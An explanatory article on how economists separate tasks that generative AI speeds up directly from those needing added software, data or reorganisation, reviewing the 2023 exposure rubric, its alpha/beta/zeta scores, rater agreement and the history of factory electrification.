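# Direct and Indirect Exposure to Generative AI: Which Tasks a Tool Speeds Up at Once and Which Need Other Changes First

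## Tasks, exposure and complementary change: the background

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT make some kinds of work faster as soon as a worker starts using them. Other kinds get faster only after somebody has built software around the model, given it access to an employer's data or changed how the work is done. Economists who study AI and employment call the first case direct exposure and the second indirect exposure. In the best-known estimate, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a language model alone could make about 15% of US work tasks significantly faster at the same quality, and further software would raise the share to between 47 and 56%.

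A clerk at an insurance company might have two tasks in a morning. The first is to rewrite a stiff letter to a policyholder in plainer language. The clerk pastes the letter into a chatbot, asks for a simpler version, reads it over and sends it. Nobody else at the company has to do anything. The second is to answer customers who want to know where their claims stand. The same chatbot can write a fluent reply, but the reply would be useless because the chatbot has no access to the claims files. To speed up this task, the company has to connect a model to its records, decide which files the model may read, and show the suggested answers on the screen where the clerk already works. The 2023 rubric, a set of written rules for labelling tasks, puts rewriting text in the direct class and searching an organisation's records in the class that needs added software.

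### Why economists count tasks

The clerk's job contains both tasks, so there is no single answer to whether AI can speed it up. Economists therefore treat a job as a bundle of tasks and judge each task separately. Before generative AI, researchers used this approach to show that earlier waves of technology displaced workers mainly from routine, repetitive tasks. It suits language models well because their abilities vary so much from task to task. In a March 2026 study for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Massenkoff and McCrory note that AI can do some of a teacher's work, such as grading homework, but cannot manage a classroom. Eloundou and colleagues note that an occupation in which AI tools could do nearly all of the work would be rare.

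The list of tasks usually comes from O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its current release has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, along with data on skills, knowledge, education and working conditions. The database's update log, *What's New?* (2026), dates that release to August 2026 and reports that 912 occupations have data from people who do the job or from occupational experts. Each task statement is a sentence in ordinary English. For survey researchers, one statement covers preparing and presenting summaries of survey data, with tables and graphs, and another covers consulting clients about what they need from a survey.

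Alongside the tasks, the database has 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general and can be shared by several occupations. A rater has far fewer of them to read, but they blur differences that matter here. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of carrying out sales or other financial transactions, an activity that applies both to a casino cage cashier who cashes cheques for people at the window and to an online merchant who confirms orders by e-mail. A rater who sees only the activity cannot tell which of the two jobs it describes.

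To score an occupation, researchers first have a person or a language model judge every task, and then average the judgements. The average needs weights. The database's documentation, *Task Statements*, defines a core task as one with a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, and calls the rest supplemental. Eloundou and colleagues give a core task twice the weight of a supplemental one in most of their occupation scores. Suppose an occupation has six core and four supplemental tasks, and a rater finds four of the core tasks and one of the supplemental tasks exposed. The score is then

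(4 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (6 × 2 + 4 × 1) = 9/16, or about 56%.

With equal weights, the exposed share would be five tasks out of ten, or 50%. Multiplying by the number of people in each occupation gives figures for the whole workforce, such as the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed.

The 56% and 50% figures are not shares of the working week, because a task that takes ten minutes a month can count as much as one that fills every morning. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. The Anthropic study weights tasks by the time workers spend on them, which solves part of the problem.

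A deeper objection is that jobs may not divide neatly into tasks. Eloundou and colleagues concede that a list of tasks can omit unwritten skills that a competent worker needs, and that some tasks have to be finished before others can start. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that a firm which adopts AI may change its whole work process, so that some tasks disappear without a machine taking them over. A score for such a task does not measure the risk to the worker who used to do it. The objection is especially strong for indirect exposure, where the gain may come from the change in the process itself.

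### Exposure is not adoption, productivity or job loss

In this research, a task is exposed if AI could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Exposure is a judgement about technical possibility, but readers often mistake it for adoption (people actually do the task with AI), a productivity gain (the firm gets more output from the same inputs) or job loss.

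One medical task shows how exposure and adoption can differ. Raters in the 2023 study marked "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed, meaning that a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no further software. The Anthropic researchers thought the rating reasonable but had not observed Claude performing the task. Where nobody uses the tool, it can neither raise output nor displace workers. Their records cover only one company's products, however, so some clinics may be using another model for this task. The researchers list legal constraints, specific software requirements and human verification among the general reasons why use falls short of what is possible, but they did not establish which of these holds back drug refills.

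The researchers who build the scores know these limits. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which uses the 2023 scores to study working conditions, warns that they are not a record of workers completing tasks with AI. The *AI and jobs* review adds that exposure measures in general do not indicate how likely adoption is, because they are built without reference to wages, investment costs or prices. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) observes that usage data, by contrast, show what workers are doing rather than what they could be doing, and can severely understate what AI can do in sectors where organisations are slow to adopt it.

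Adoption does not guarantee much of a productivity gain either. If the insurance clerk spends four hours of a 40-hour week on letters and a chatbot halves that time, the clerk saves two hours, or 5% of the week. The company gains only if the clerk uses those two hours productively, and it gains less if a supervisor still has to read and sign each letter at the old pace.

Exposure alone does not show whether workers will lose their jobs, because Eloundou and colleagues define it to include both technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them. Workers' prospects also depend on factors other than their tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) names the capacity to adapt to displacement, and adds that adoption is less likely than the scores suggest for tasks that workers do not want automated. When the Anthropic researchers compared the most exposed US workers with unexposed ones in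 March 2026, they found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022, but they found tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations.

### General-purpose technologies and co-invention

Economists had a theory of delayed gains from new technology long before generative AI. A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, finds uses across most of the economy and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in a 1995 passage quoted in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), called most general-purpose technologies "enabling technologies", meaning that they open opportunities but others must work out the solutions. Each improvement in the basic technology gives its users more reason to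 invent things that build on it, and those inventions spread its benefits.

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, use the term co-invention for the experiments and discoveries by which users make a new technology valuable to themselves. Users invent complements, meaning the software, training, procedures and job descriptions without which the technology gives only part of its benefit.

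Bresnahan and Greenstein studied why organisations were slow to replace mainframes, their large central computers, with networks of smaller machines. In the late 1980s technologists had expected a reasonably quick switch. The new systems were easier to use, and investors took the threat seriously enough that the market value of mainframe makers fell sharply. Using surveys that covered more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States, they tested several popular explanations for the delay, including that suppliers had locked in their customers and that computer departments were obstructing change. The data supported neither of these. Organisations were slow because it was hard to rebuild their work around a new kind of system, especially where their applications were complex or unique to them. Commercial software did little to make this easier. The study relies on proxies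 for the cost of this rebuilding, or co-invention, because firms do not record it separately, but it tests rival explanations, unlike most discussions of slow adoption.

Most of the cost of a new system can lie outside hardware and software. The National Academies' *Openness and Innovation*, a workshop summary, describes a system that lets bank customers check their balances from home, a task much like the insurance clerk's second. Changing people's jobs, including the necessary planning, retraining and testing, would account for roughly 70% of the cost of inventing such a system. One participant said that 90 to 95% of the cost of a major re-engineering project goes on training, testing, data conversion and other items besides hardware and software. These figures are rough, and the summary notes that such costs are difficult to measure.

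### Motors on the old shafts

The standard historical case is the electrification of factories. The economist Paul David brought it into the debate about computers with his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". He wanted to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity, and found a parallel in the slow start of electric power. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories around 1900, some two decades after the invention of the light bulb.

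*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work called for. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running. Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, and for years they mostly put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms.

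In the next arrangement, group drive, each cluster of machines had its own motor and a shorter shaft. Some firms planned new buildings around it as early as the 1890s. Unit drive came last and gave every machine its own motor. The overhead shafts disappeared, and managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. Unit drive spread slowly, and engineers were still defending group drive in 1926.

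Devine's figures show that factories gained far more from the extra output of unit drive than from the fuel savings of group drive. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even the largest savings came to less than 1% of total cost. Manufacturers who switched to unit drive often reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, repeated by enthusiasts, but the gap would remain large even if they were considerably exaggerated.

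For the economy as a whole, the gain arrived in the 1920s. David and Wright calculate that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in US manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after some three decades below 1%. Over the same ten years, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. They attribute only part of the growth to reorganised factories, because power had also become cheaper, investment was strong, and the end of mass immigration had pushed up wages and changed how firms hired and kept workers. The gain had been delayed partly because many owners had serviceable steam-era plants that were not yet profitable to scrap. Later economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for a related pattern, in which productivity looks weak while firms invest in complements and recovers afterwards.

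A clerk who pastes a letter into a chatbot is like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shaft. Connecting the model to the claims files is more like moving the machines. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Replacing the engine with a motor brought a large factory very little benefit, whereas a directly exposed task is by definition one that a language model can cut to half the time or less. A language model can also write software, whereas a motor could not help redesign the factory. Eloundou and colleagues expected that models would help to build the tools around them, making those tools cheaper and less dependent on expert engineers. If so, co-invention could go faster for AI systems than it did for electric factories. But the organisations Bresnahan and Greenstein studied could buy software too, and they were delayed by the need to reorganise.

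### Is the split sound?

The history makes it plausible that the gains from AI come in two stages, first from the tool and then from the changes around it, but it does not show that anyone can sort today's tasks into these two groups. It remains open whether the split between direct and indirect exposure is defined well enough for different raters to classify the same task and product the same way, and whether the evidence supports the split. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) treats an exposure score as a measurement of something that nobody can observe directly, so that researchers have to demonstrate its validity. The same paper cites a systematic review in which different methods often reached contradictory conclusions.

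The distinction between direct and indirect exposure can be tested. Workers who receive only a chatbot should speed up much more on tasks like the clerk's letter than on tasks like the claims enquiries. Firms that connect the model to their records, or rearrange work around it, should see gains that firms with only a subscription do not. If chatbots alone helped equally with both kinds of task, or if these further changes added nothing, there would be little reason to distinguish the two classes.

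## How the 2023 rubric separates direct from software-dependent exposure

Eloundou and colleagues sorted 19,265 O\*NET tasks by exposure, and economists still use their labels in 2026. *Who Counts as Exposed?* calls these labels the dominant benchmark. A rater using the rubric reads a short description of a task, imagines an ordinary worker doing it with a particular language model, and picks one of four labels. The assumptions about the model, the worker and the time saved determine which label many tasks get.

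### The imagined model and worker

The rater has to imagine "the most powerful OpenAI large language model". The model can only take in and produce text, and the context it needs for a task must fit into 2,000 words. It has no facts from the past year unless the user supplies them.

The worker reaches this model through ChatGPT or the OpenAI Playground, a web page for trying out models. When the raters did their work, both offered models of the GPT-3.5 family but not yet GPT-4. The researchers had already seen GPT-4, and they acknowledge that its abilities strongly motivated the rubric. A rater could therefore have had either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in mind, and the two differ considerably.

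The 2,000-word limit alone can change a task's label. The insurance clerk's two-page letter fits easily into the model's context, so rewriting it counts as direct exposure. A sixty-page claims file does not fit, so summarising it requires software that splits up or searches the file. The clerk may see both tasks as much the same kind of work. Later products can accept longer texts, which removes part of the reason for treating long documents separately.

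The imagined worker has average expertise in the occupation. Besides the model, this worker has any software or hardware mentioned in the task description and the tools usually available through a laptop, such as a microphone, but no other physical tools or materials. Expertise matters because a novice may need an hour for a memo that an expert writes in fifteen minutes, and a chatbot would save them very different amounts of time. When judging direct exposure, the rater does not have to consider who approves or pays for the tool.

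The rater then judges whether the worker could finish the task in half the time or less, with output of equal quality. If quality drops, the task does not count as exposed, however much time the worker saves. If the model cuts the time to write a report from an hour to 30 minutes, with no loss of quality, the task is exposed. If the model cuts it only to 35 minutes, the full rubric classes the task as unexposed, like bricklaying. The shorter summary in the body of the paper describes unexposed tasks as those with "no or minimal reduction" in time, which leaves it unclear how to class a 25-minute saving.

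Because the work must be of equal quality, time spent checking and correcting the output should count toward the time the task takes. The rubric does not mention checking, so raters had to think of it themselves. Eloundou and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that a model's usefulness to lawyers depends on whether they can trust its output without going back to the original documents. The equal-quality test is also weak in such cases because it relies on the recipient's judgment, and a client who receives a legal memo may be unable to spot a wrong citation.

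"GPTs are GPTs" calls the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" but gives reasons for it. Half is easy for a rater to picture. The researchers expected people to adopt AI first, and most widely, where it saved a lot of time. They also guessed that savings in real workplaces would fall short of the estimates, so they preferred a high threshold. When they labelled tasks themselves as a check, they found that the threshold corresponded closely to whether the model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. That gives the threshold some meaning, but the scores still miss moderate savings. If a tool cut a quarter off the time for every task in an occupation, the occupation would score zero.

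### The labels E0 to E3

**E0 (no exposure)** covers tasks that miss the threshold and tasks that involve a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations. In the rubric's example, an inspector adjusts, cleans or repairs faulty products, and more than half of that work must be done by hand.

**E1, direct exposure.** Here the chatbot alone is enough to halve the time. The rubric lists tasks that a worker can reduce to one of these:

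- writing and transforming text or code according to complex instructions
- editing existing text or code to a specification
- writing code to do something that people used to do by hand
- translating
- summarising medium-length documents
- giving feedback on documents
- answering questions about a document
- generating questions that a user might want to ask about a document

The worked example for E1 is more ambitious than the tasks on the list. In it, computer scientists apply "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create or apply new technology. The task is rated E1 because a model can learn the theory in training and the principles to be adapted can fit into a prompt. One could object that knowing the theory is often the quick part of such work.

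**E2 (exposure through added software)** covers tasks where the chatbot alone may not halve the time, but "it is easy to imagine additional software" that would. Such software might summarise documents longer than 2,000 words, fetch current facts from the internet or search an organisation's own records. The rubric also describes five possible products. One would summarise a home goods company's latest internal data for its product and marketing teams, and another would suggest replies for customer service agents in real time. A third would summarise all previous cases in an area for a law firm and draft research memos. A fourth would let a teacher upload a marking scheme and a class's essays, then give each essay a letter grade. The fifth would gather current facts and write news summaries in different languages.

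**E3, exposure with image capabilities.** The worker also has a system that can view, caption and create images, but cannot handle video or take precise measurements from a picture. Examples are reading text from PDFs and editing digital images. The rubric requires a "significant" reduction in time for this label and does not repeat the 50% figure. It keeps E3 separate to make labelling easier, but all the paper's analyses merge E3 with E2, so the figures for software-dependent exposure include image work.

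Eloundou and colleagues gave added software so much weight partly because they expected plain chatbots to remain unreliable for many tasks. They mention Casetext, a legal research tool that searches and summarises material to reduce the risk that GPT-4 gets the details of a case wrong. They also note that software can easily supply facts GPT-4 may lack, such as the time.

A worker can check an E1 label by opening ChatGPT and timing the task, but checking an E2 label may require someone to build the software first. The rubric does not limit what that software may cost or how long it may take to build, and it does not require that any employer would want it. The size of the E2 class therefore depends partly on how freely raters imagine software that could be built.

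### Three hard cases

The rubric includes three worked examples of E2, and in none of them is missing software clearly the main obstacle.

Scheduling dining reservations gets an E2 rating because somebody could build a tool that lets people ask a language model to book through Resy. The task gets this rating even though, according to the rubric's explanation, it is unclear what the model would add to existing booking services such as Resy. Whether the tool would halve the time depends on how people book now. It could save a lot of time compared with telephoning restaurants, but most of that saving would come from Resy. Compared with using Resy directly, it might save a few seconds.

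Negotiating purchases or contracts also gets E2. Each party could write down its point of view and let a language model resolve any disputes. This would take very little software, since one of them could paste both statements into ChatGPT. According to the explanation, many people would also have to accept the new tools, which is harder. A buyer cannot negotiate this way unless the seller agrees. A rater could also have defended E0, because negotiation usually involves a lot of human interaction.

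The remaining example is an allergist who prescribes medication. The model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions and case notes, but a human still has to make the final decision. Further software seems unlikely to change much. If drafting takes most of the allergist's time, a chatbot might be enough and the label should be E1. If most of the time goes into the decision, and the allergist must still make it with the same care, the label should be E0. E2 seems to be a middle category here for tasks that a model can partly do. By contrast, authorising drug refills counted as fully exposed, although it also needs someone with the authority to approve them.

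These examples match the kinds of task that raters had trouble with. Eloundou and colleagues did not study disagreements rigorously, but they noticed that both people and GPT-4 tended to get "stuck" on certain tasks. Some would require several people to change their habits or expectations, as in meetings and negotiations. Others fall under a regulation or norm that calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy, as in counselling. Raters also got stuck where an existing technology could already do the job, as with reservations. The worked examples label three tasks but give raters no general rule for labelling others.

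E2 is defined by software, but some of the gains it covers depend on people agreeing to work differently or on a professional's decision, so an E2 share does not measure what programmers could deliver on their own.

### Alpha, beta and zeta

To turn labels into a score for an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues calculate the share of its tasks in each class. With E1 and E2 standing for those shares, and E3 included in E2, the three scores are

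alpha = E1

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2

zeta = E1 + E2.

Take an invented occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, five are E2 and three are E0. Its scores are

alpha = 2/10 = 0.20

beta = (2 + 0.5 × 5)/10 = 0.45

zeta = (2 + 5)/10 = 0.70.

"GPTs are GPTs" treats alpha as a lower bound on the share of exposed tasks and zeta as an upper bound. It uses beta for most of its analysis.

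If another rater decides that one of the five E2 tasks needs only a chatbot, alpha rises from 0.20 to 0.30, beta rises to 0.50, and zeta stays at 0.70. Alpha depends completely on where raters draw the line between direct and software-dependent exposure, while zeta does not depend on it at all. In many summaries, an occupation counts as highly exposed once its beta reaches 0.50, as this one now does.

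The half weight is meant to reflect the extra investment a firm needs before it can use the technology through complementary tools. Eloundou and colleagues did not estimate that investment, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* describes the weight as a choice that no data can settle. An E2 task has to meet the same 50% threshold as an E1 task, so the lower weight does not represent a smaller time saving. One could read it as a discount for the cost of the software or as an even chance that somebody will build it. Both readings give the same arithmetic, but they would require different evidence.

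Beta is also easy to misread as a share of tasks. The invented occupation has a beta of 0.45, but seven of its ten tasks are exposed in some way. If every task in an occupation needed added software, its beta would be 0.50, even though a chatbot alone could not halve the time for any of them.

### How much work falls into each class

Both people and an early version of GPT-4 did the labelling. The authors labelled a large sample, including the work activities that clearly required physical effort or dexterity. Contracted annotators with experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labelled the rest. They mostly rated O\*NET's broader work activities, along with a subset of the tasks, and the authors then converted the activity labels into task labels. GPT-4 rated every task-occupation pair.

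| | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across all tasks, human raters | 15% | 31% | 47% |
| Average across all tasks, GPT-4 | 14% | 35% | 56% |
| US workers in occupations that score about half or more | 3% | 19% | 49% |
| Occupations that score half or more, human raters | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |

By the human ratings, including added software roughly triples the share of exposed tasks, from 15 to 47%, but raises the share of workers in highly exposed occupations about sixteenfold, from 3 to 49%. The second increase is larger largely because the cut-off for high exposure is half of an occupation's tasks. Most occupations have some directly exposed tasks, but very few reach the cut-off on alpha, which counts only direct exposure. With software included, the average occupation comes close to the cut-off, and nearly half of all workers are in occupations above it. The sixteenfold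 increase therefore does not mean that software makes AI sixteen times as useful.

Eloundou and colleagues describe the widely quoted 19% of workers as having at least half their tasks exposed, but that figure comes from beta, which counts directly exposed tasks in full and tasks that need added software as half. Their estimate that 80% of workers are in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed also uses beta. An occupation could reach that 10% with no directly exposed tasks if a fifth of its tasks needed added software.

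Occupations differ greatly in how much software adds to their exposure. Human raters gave survey researchers an alpha of 75.0% and a beta of 84.4%. These scores fit a job in which 12 of every 16 tasks are directly exposed, three depend on software and one is unexposed. Tax preparers had a zeta of 100% but were not among the five highest occupations on alpha or beta. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roofers' helpers, had no exposed tasks on any measure. Nearly all of them involve physical work.

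The skills associated with exposure can depend on which score is used. Eloundou and colleagues compared exposure with the importance of different skills and found that, with other skills held constant, occupations relying on mathematics tended to have lower alphas but higher betas. Occupations relying on programming or writing tended to score higher on both. Chatbots in early 2023 were good with words and code, but the raters apparently expected many quantitative jobs to benefit only once someone had connected a chatbot to other tools.

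Eloundou and colleagues report similar figures in the version published in *Science* in 2024. They find that a language model with a simple interface and only general training could affect more than half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs. With current and likely future software, the share rises to just over 46%. The news site Tech Brew (2024) described the 1.8% as jobs in which AI could perform more than half the tasks. That is a stronger claim, because AI that halves the time for a task may still leave a person to do the other half. In a passage that Tech Brew quotes, Eloundou and colleagues doubt that anyone can determine in advance whether language models will augment jobs or automate them.

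### How far the raters agree

On average, human raters labeled 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 labeled 14%. Two raters can reach the same total while choosing different tasks, so only a task-by-task comparison of their labels can show whether they agree.

On whether a task was E1 or not, people and GPT-4 agreed in 80.8% of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, because E1 is rare. Suppose each rater kept the same share of E1 labels but assigned them at random. Both would choose E1 for 0.15 × 0.14 of the tasks, and both would choose something else for 0.85 × 0.86. Chance agreement would therefore be

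(0.15 × 0.14) + (0.85 × 0.86) = 0.021 + 0.731 = 0.752, or about 75%.

The raters did less than six percentage points better than that. The correlation between their E1 labels was only 0.22, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

They agreed much better on whether a task was exposed at all, which is the distinction behind zeta. The raw figure was 82.1%, hardly higher than for E1. But since about half of all tasks are exposed in this wider sense, chance would produce only

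(0.47 × 0.56) + (0.53 × 0.44) = 0.496, or about 50%.

The correlation here was 0.65.

The published figures also allow an estimate of how many tasks both people and GPT-4 labeled E1. If people chose E1 for 15% of tasks and GPT-4 for 14%, and they disagreed on 19.2%, both must have chosen it for about 5%, because (15 + 14 − 19.2)/2 = 4.9. GPT-4 thus gave the direct label to only about a third of the tasks that people did. For exposure of any kind, the same calculation gives an overlap of about 43% of all tasks, or nine in ten of those that people considered exposed.

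Both raters considered 43% of tasks exposed. They agreed on the exact class (E0, E1 or E2) for 65.6% of all tasks, 16.5 points below their agreement on whether a task was exposed at all. The difference consists of tasks that one rater called direct and the other called software-dependent, which make up nearly 39% of the tasks both considered exposed. If the raters had divided all their jointly exposed tasks between the two classes at random, keeping their own proportions, they would have differed on roughly 43% of them. So once both had decided that AI could help with a task, they agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a chatbot would be enough.

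The lists of the five occupations with the highest alphas show the same problem, since no occupation appears in both the human list and GPT-4's. Human raters' scores put interpreters and translators, survey researchers, poets and other creative writers, animal scientists, and public relations specialists at the top. GPT-4's top five were mathematicians, correspondence clerks, blockchain engineers, court reporters and proofreaders. GPT-4 rated all of the mathematicians' tasks as directly exposed. Human raters also considered them all exposed, but their scores imply that they put at least two-fifths in the software class.

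A likely reason is that raters can tell from an O\*NET task statement whether the work is desk work or manual work, but can rarely learn enough from it to separate E1 from E2. A rater who reads "Prepare and present summaries of survey data" cannot tell whether the material fits into 2,000 words or is in a database that the chatbot cannot access.

Some of the disagreement, though, comes from how Eloundou and colleagues organised the rating. People mostly judged broad activities, usually without knowing which occupations these belonged to, whereas GPT-4 judged specific tasks with the occupation attached. The wording also differed slightly, because the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's version to agree better with a set of human labels. These differences affected zeta as well, and agreement on zeta was still good, so they cannot easily explain the whole gap. But they may well have reduced agreement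 more on the finer distinction. Eloundou and colleagues collected extra labels where people and GPT-4 disagreed strongly, but their reliability figures do not compare one group of human raters with another. That comparison would have helped show whether the disagreement came from a vague boundary or from a difference between people and machines.

"GPTs are GPTs" also compares GPT-4's labels under two slightly different versions of the rubric. The correlation was 0.61 for E1 and 0.68 for exposure of any kind, so the direct label was again slightly less stable. The change of wording also lowered the average occupation's beta from 0.33 to 0.26. GPT-4's direct labels agreed far more closely across the two wordings than they did with people's labels. This consistency does not make the labels correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

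Averages for whole occupations are more reliable than single labels because some of the errors cancel out. On beta, people and GPT-4 ranked occupations in broadly the same way, although people tended to score the most exposed occupations higher than GPT-4 did. The scores also correlate with several older measures of exposure to software and machine learning. These checks support the general picture of which occupations are exposed, but they are weak evidence for the split between direct and software-dependent exposure, because two occupations can have the same beta even if one has mostly direct tasks and the other mostly software-dependent ones.

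Newer models have made the reliability problem look worse. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave three frontier models the same rubric and tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement fell as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, but Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed.

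Some of this spread could arise if the newer models judged tasks by what current AI can do and ignored the limits written into the 2023 rubric. That would not explain why models of about the same age differ so much. *AI Exposure Scores* reports that the disagreements in the study by Yin and colleagues were largest for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work. People and GPT-4 agreed fairly well in 2023 on which tasks were exposed, but not every model gives similar ratings.

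Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's reach. This objection applies fully to studies that use only model ratings. Eloundou and colleagues also had human ratings, which they present as their main results, but they treat neither set as the truth.

The human ratings have their own weaknesses, which the paper acknowledges. The annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they may have misjudged how well a model would do in work they did not know. According to the paper, good labels would have to come from people who do the job or know it in depth. The paper also acknowledges that a task can contain sub-tasks that differ in how easily a machine could do them, and that models may perform worse in practice than in theory, especially on complex, open-ended or specialised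 work. The study covers only the United States. Alpha excludes image processing, although GPT-4 could already do it, so a task that a worker could speed up by showing the model a picture did not count as directly exposed.

Researchers who use the scores today often take the GPT-4 ratings rather than the human ones. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, for example, uses the GPT-4 ratings from a public data file that names the three scores alpha, beta and gamma. For alpha, the direct exposure score, the choice of rater can change the conclusion. O\*NET groups occupations by how much preparation they require. In GPT-4's ratings, direct exposure is almost the same in the group that includes lawyers and pharmacists (13% of tasks) as in the group that includes bank tellers and orderlies (12%). In the human ratings, the figures are 23% and 7%. With software included, the lawyers' group is far more exposed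 in both sets of ratings, at 76% against 27% in GPT-4's and 63% against 24% in the human ones.

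## What else a gain may require: data, redesigned work and agreement among people

An E2 task often needs more than additional software, as the rubric's hard cases show. An employer needs a more detailed list of what is missing, because programmers, department heads and regulators supply different things and work at very different speeds.

The table sorts indirect exposure into five kinds. The examples come from the insurance company whose clerk rewrites letters and answers claims enquiries.

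| What is missing | Test question | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interface or software layer | Would the task go fast enough if the model appeared inside the program where the work happens? | Suggested replies appear next to the customer's message | A software vendor or the firm's programmers |
| Access to internal data | Does the model need facts that only the firm holds? | The current status of a claim | Whoever controls the records |
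| A redesigned sequence of steps | Would the gain disappear if every step stayed where it is? | The model looks for missing documents when a claim arrives, before an adjuster opens it | The manager of the whole process |
| Agreement among several people | Must anyone besides the user change a habit or accept the result? | Repair garages agree to negotiate estimates with an automated system | Only the people concerned |
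| A rule about who may decide | Does a law, contract or policy reserve the decision for a particular person? | A licensed adjuster has to sign every refusal | Whoever made the rule |

### How long each kind takes

For *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) interviewed executives and project leaders about 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations. They chose only deployments that had delivered measurable value, and they relied mainly on what participants told them. In 61% of cases the organisation had already failed at least once. For example, one company built its recruiting system in about a month, but that was its second attempt. The times below are therefore probably shorter than most firms should expect.

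Software work can be quick. A large fintech company used an AI coding agent to move millions of lines of old data-processing code to a modern system within weeks. A technology company built an assistant for its sales staff in months because it already had an AI platform from an earlier customer support project.

A logistics company took eight weeks to prepare its data and automate the processing of the more than 100,000 repair invoices it receives each year by e-mail, fax and telephone. Seven employees used to match these invoices to templates and type them into the finance system, and the work now needs two. Before the system could run, staff had to remove years of redundant templates, and experts had to correct thousands of the model's outputs on top of their normal jobs. Pereira and colleagues also found that messy data did not stop projects, since language models could do much of the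 cleaning. Missing information is a harder problem, because a model cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down. One software executive complained that most customers maintain their knowledge bases badly.

The time needed to redesign a sequence of steps varies most. One technology company rebuilt its customer support around AI and launched it in six months, while a major bank attempting the same thing reported that such projects take years. Redesign can take decades if most of a business depends on the step being changed. According to AEI's *To understand AI adoption focus on the interdependencies*, AT&T was slow to replace its telephone operators with automatic switchboards because call switching was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Replacing the last manual boards alone took another twenty years.

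People take no typical amount of time to agree, because it depends on how much they want the change. Doctors were so tired of paperwork that hospitals adopted AI transcription without a clear financial return. Across the sample, legal, personnel, risk and compliance departments were the most frequent source of resistance (35%), ahead of the employees who would use the system (23%).

A company can change its own rules in one meeting, but changing the law may take years. Pereira and colleagues report that compliance requirements lengthened projects in financial services even where the technology was ready.

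The other changes a task needs also differ between countries. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compares the same standardised tasks across countries and finds differences in whether AI could automate them, which it attributes to digital records, formal procedures, local knowledge, trust and accountability. One insurer may need only software to handle a claims enquiry faster, while another may need a digital archive first.

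### A tool without a reorganisation, and a rule without new software

A firm can meet some of these five requirements without meeting the others. For example, it can buy an assistant already built into its e-mail and document software, which supplies an interface and some access to data, and change nothing else. Employees then follow the same steps in the same order but finish some of them faster.

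Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, describe a similar case at the bank Morgan Stanley. A wealth adviser using a tool called Debrief can see a summary, a draft follow-up e-mail and updated customer records about forty seconds after a client meeting. This work used to take thirty minutes. The adviser still meets the client and then deals with the notes, so the order of work has hardly changed, and an adviser might reasonably call Debrief a ready-made tool. But the bank had to provide data pipelines, procedures for managing the risk of model errors, and an oversight group drawn from several disciplines. Hasan and colleagues argue that generative AI looks simple to its users because organisations take on the complexity elsewhere.

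Conversely, the insurance clerk needs only a chatbot to rewrite a letter. But if a careless sentence could commit the company to paying a claim, the legal department may want a second person to approve any letter drafted with AI. The company then cannot safely take the gain until it has a new rule, even though it has the software and data it needs.

Requiring a person to approve every output may reduce productivity gains less than one would guess. In the cases that Pereira and colleagues studied, the median gain was 71% where AI handled at least four-fifths of the work alone and people reviewed exceptions, and 30% where a person approved every output. They warn that firms choose the lighter form of review for high-volume tasks whose errors are easy to correct, so the gap partly reflects the tasks. Their breakdown supports this, since field service and clinical documentation typically required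 approval of every output yet had average gains of 80% and 66%.

### How a bottleneck limits the gain

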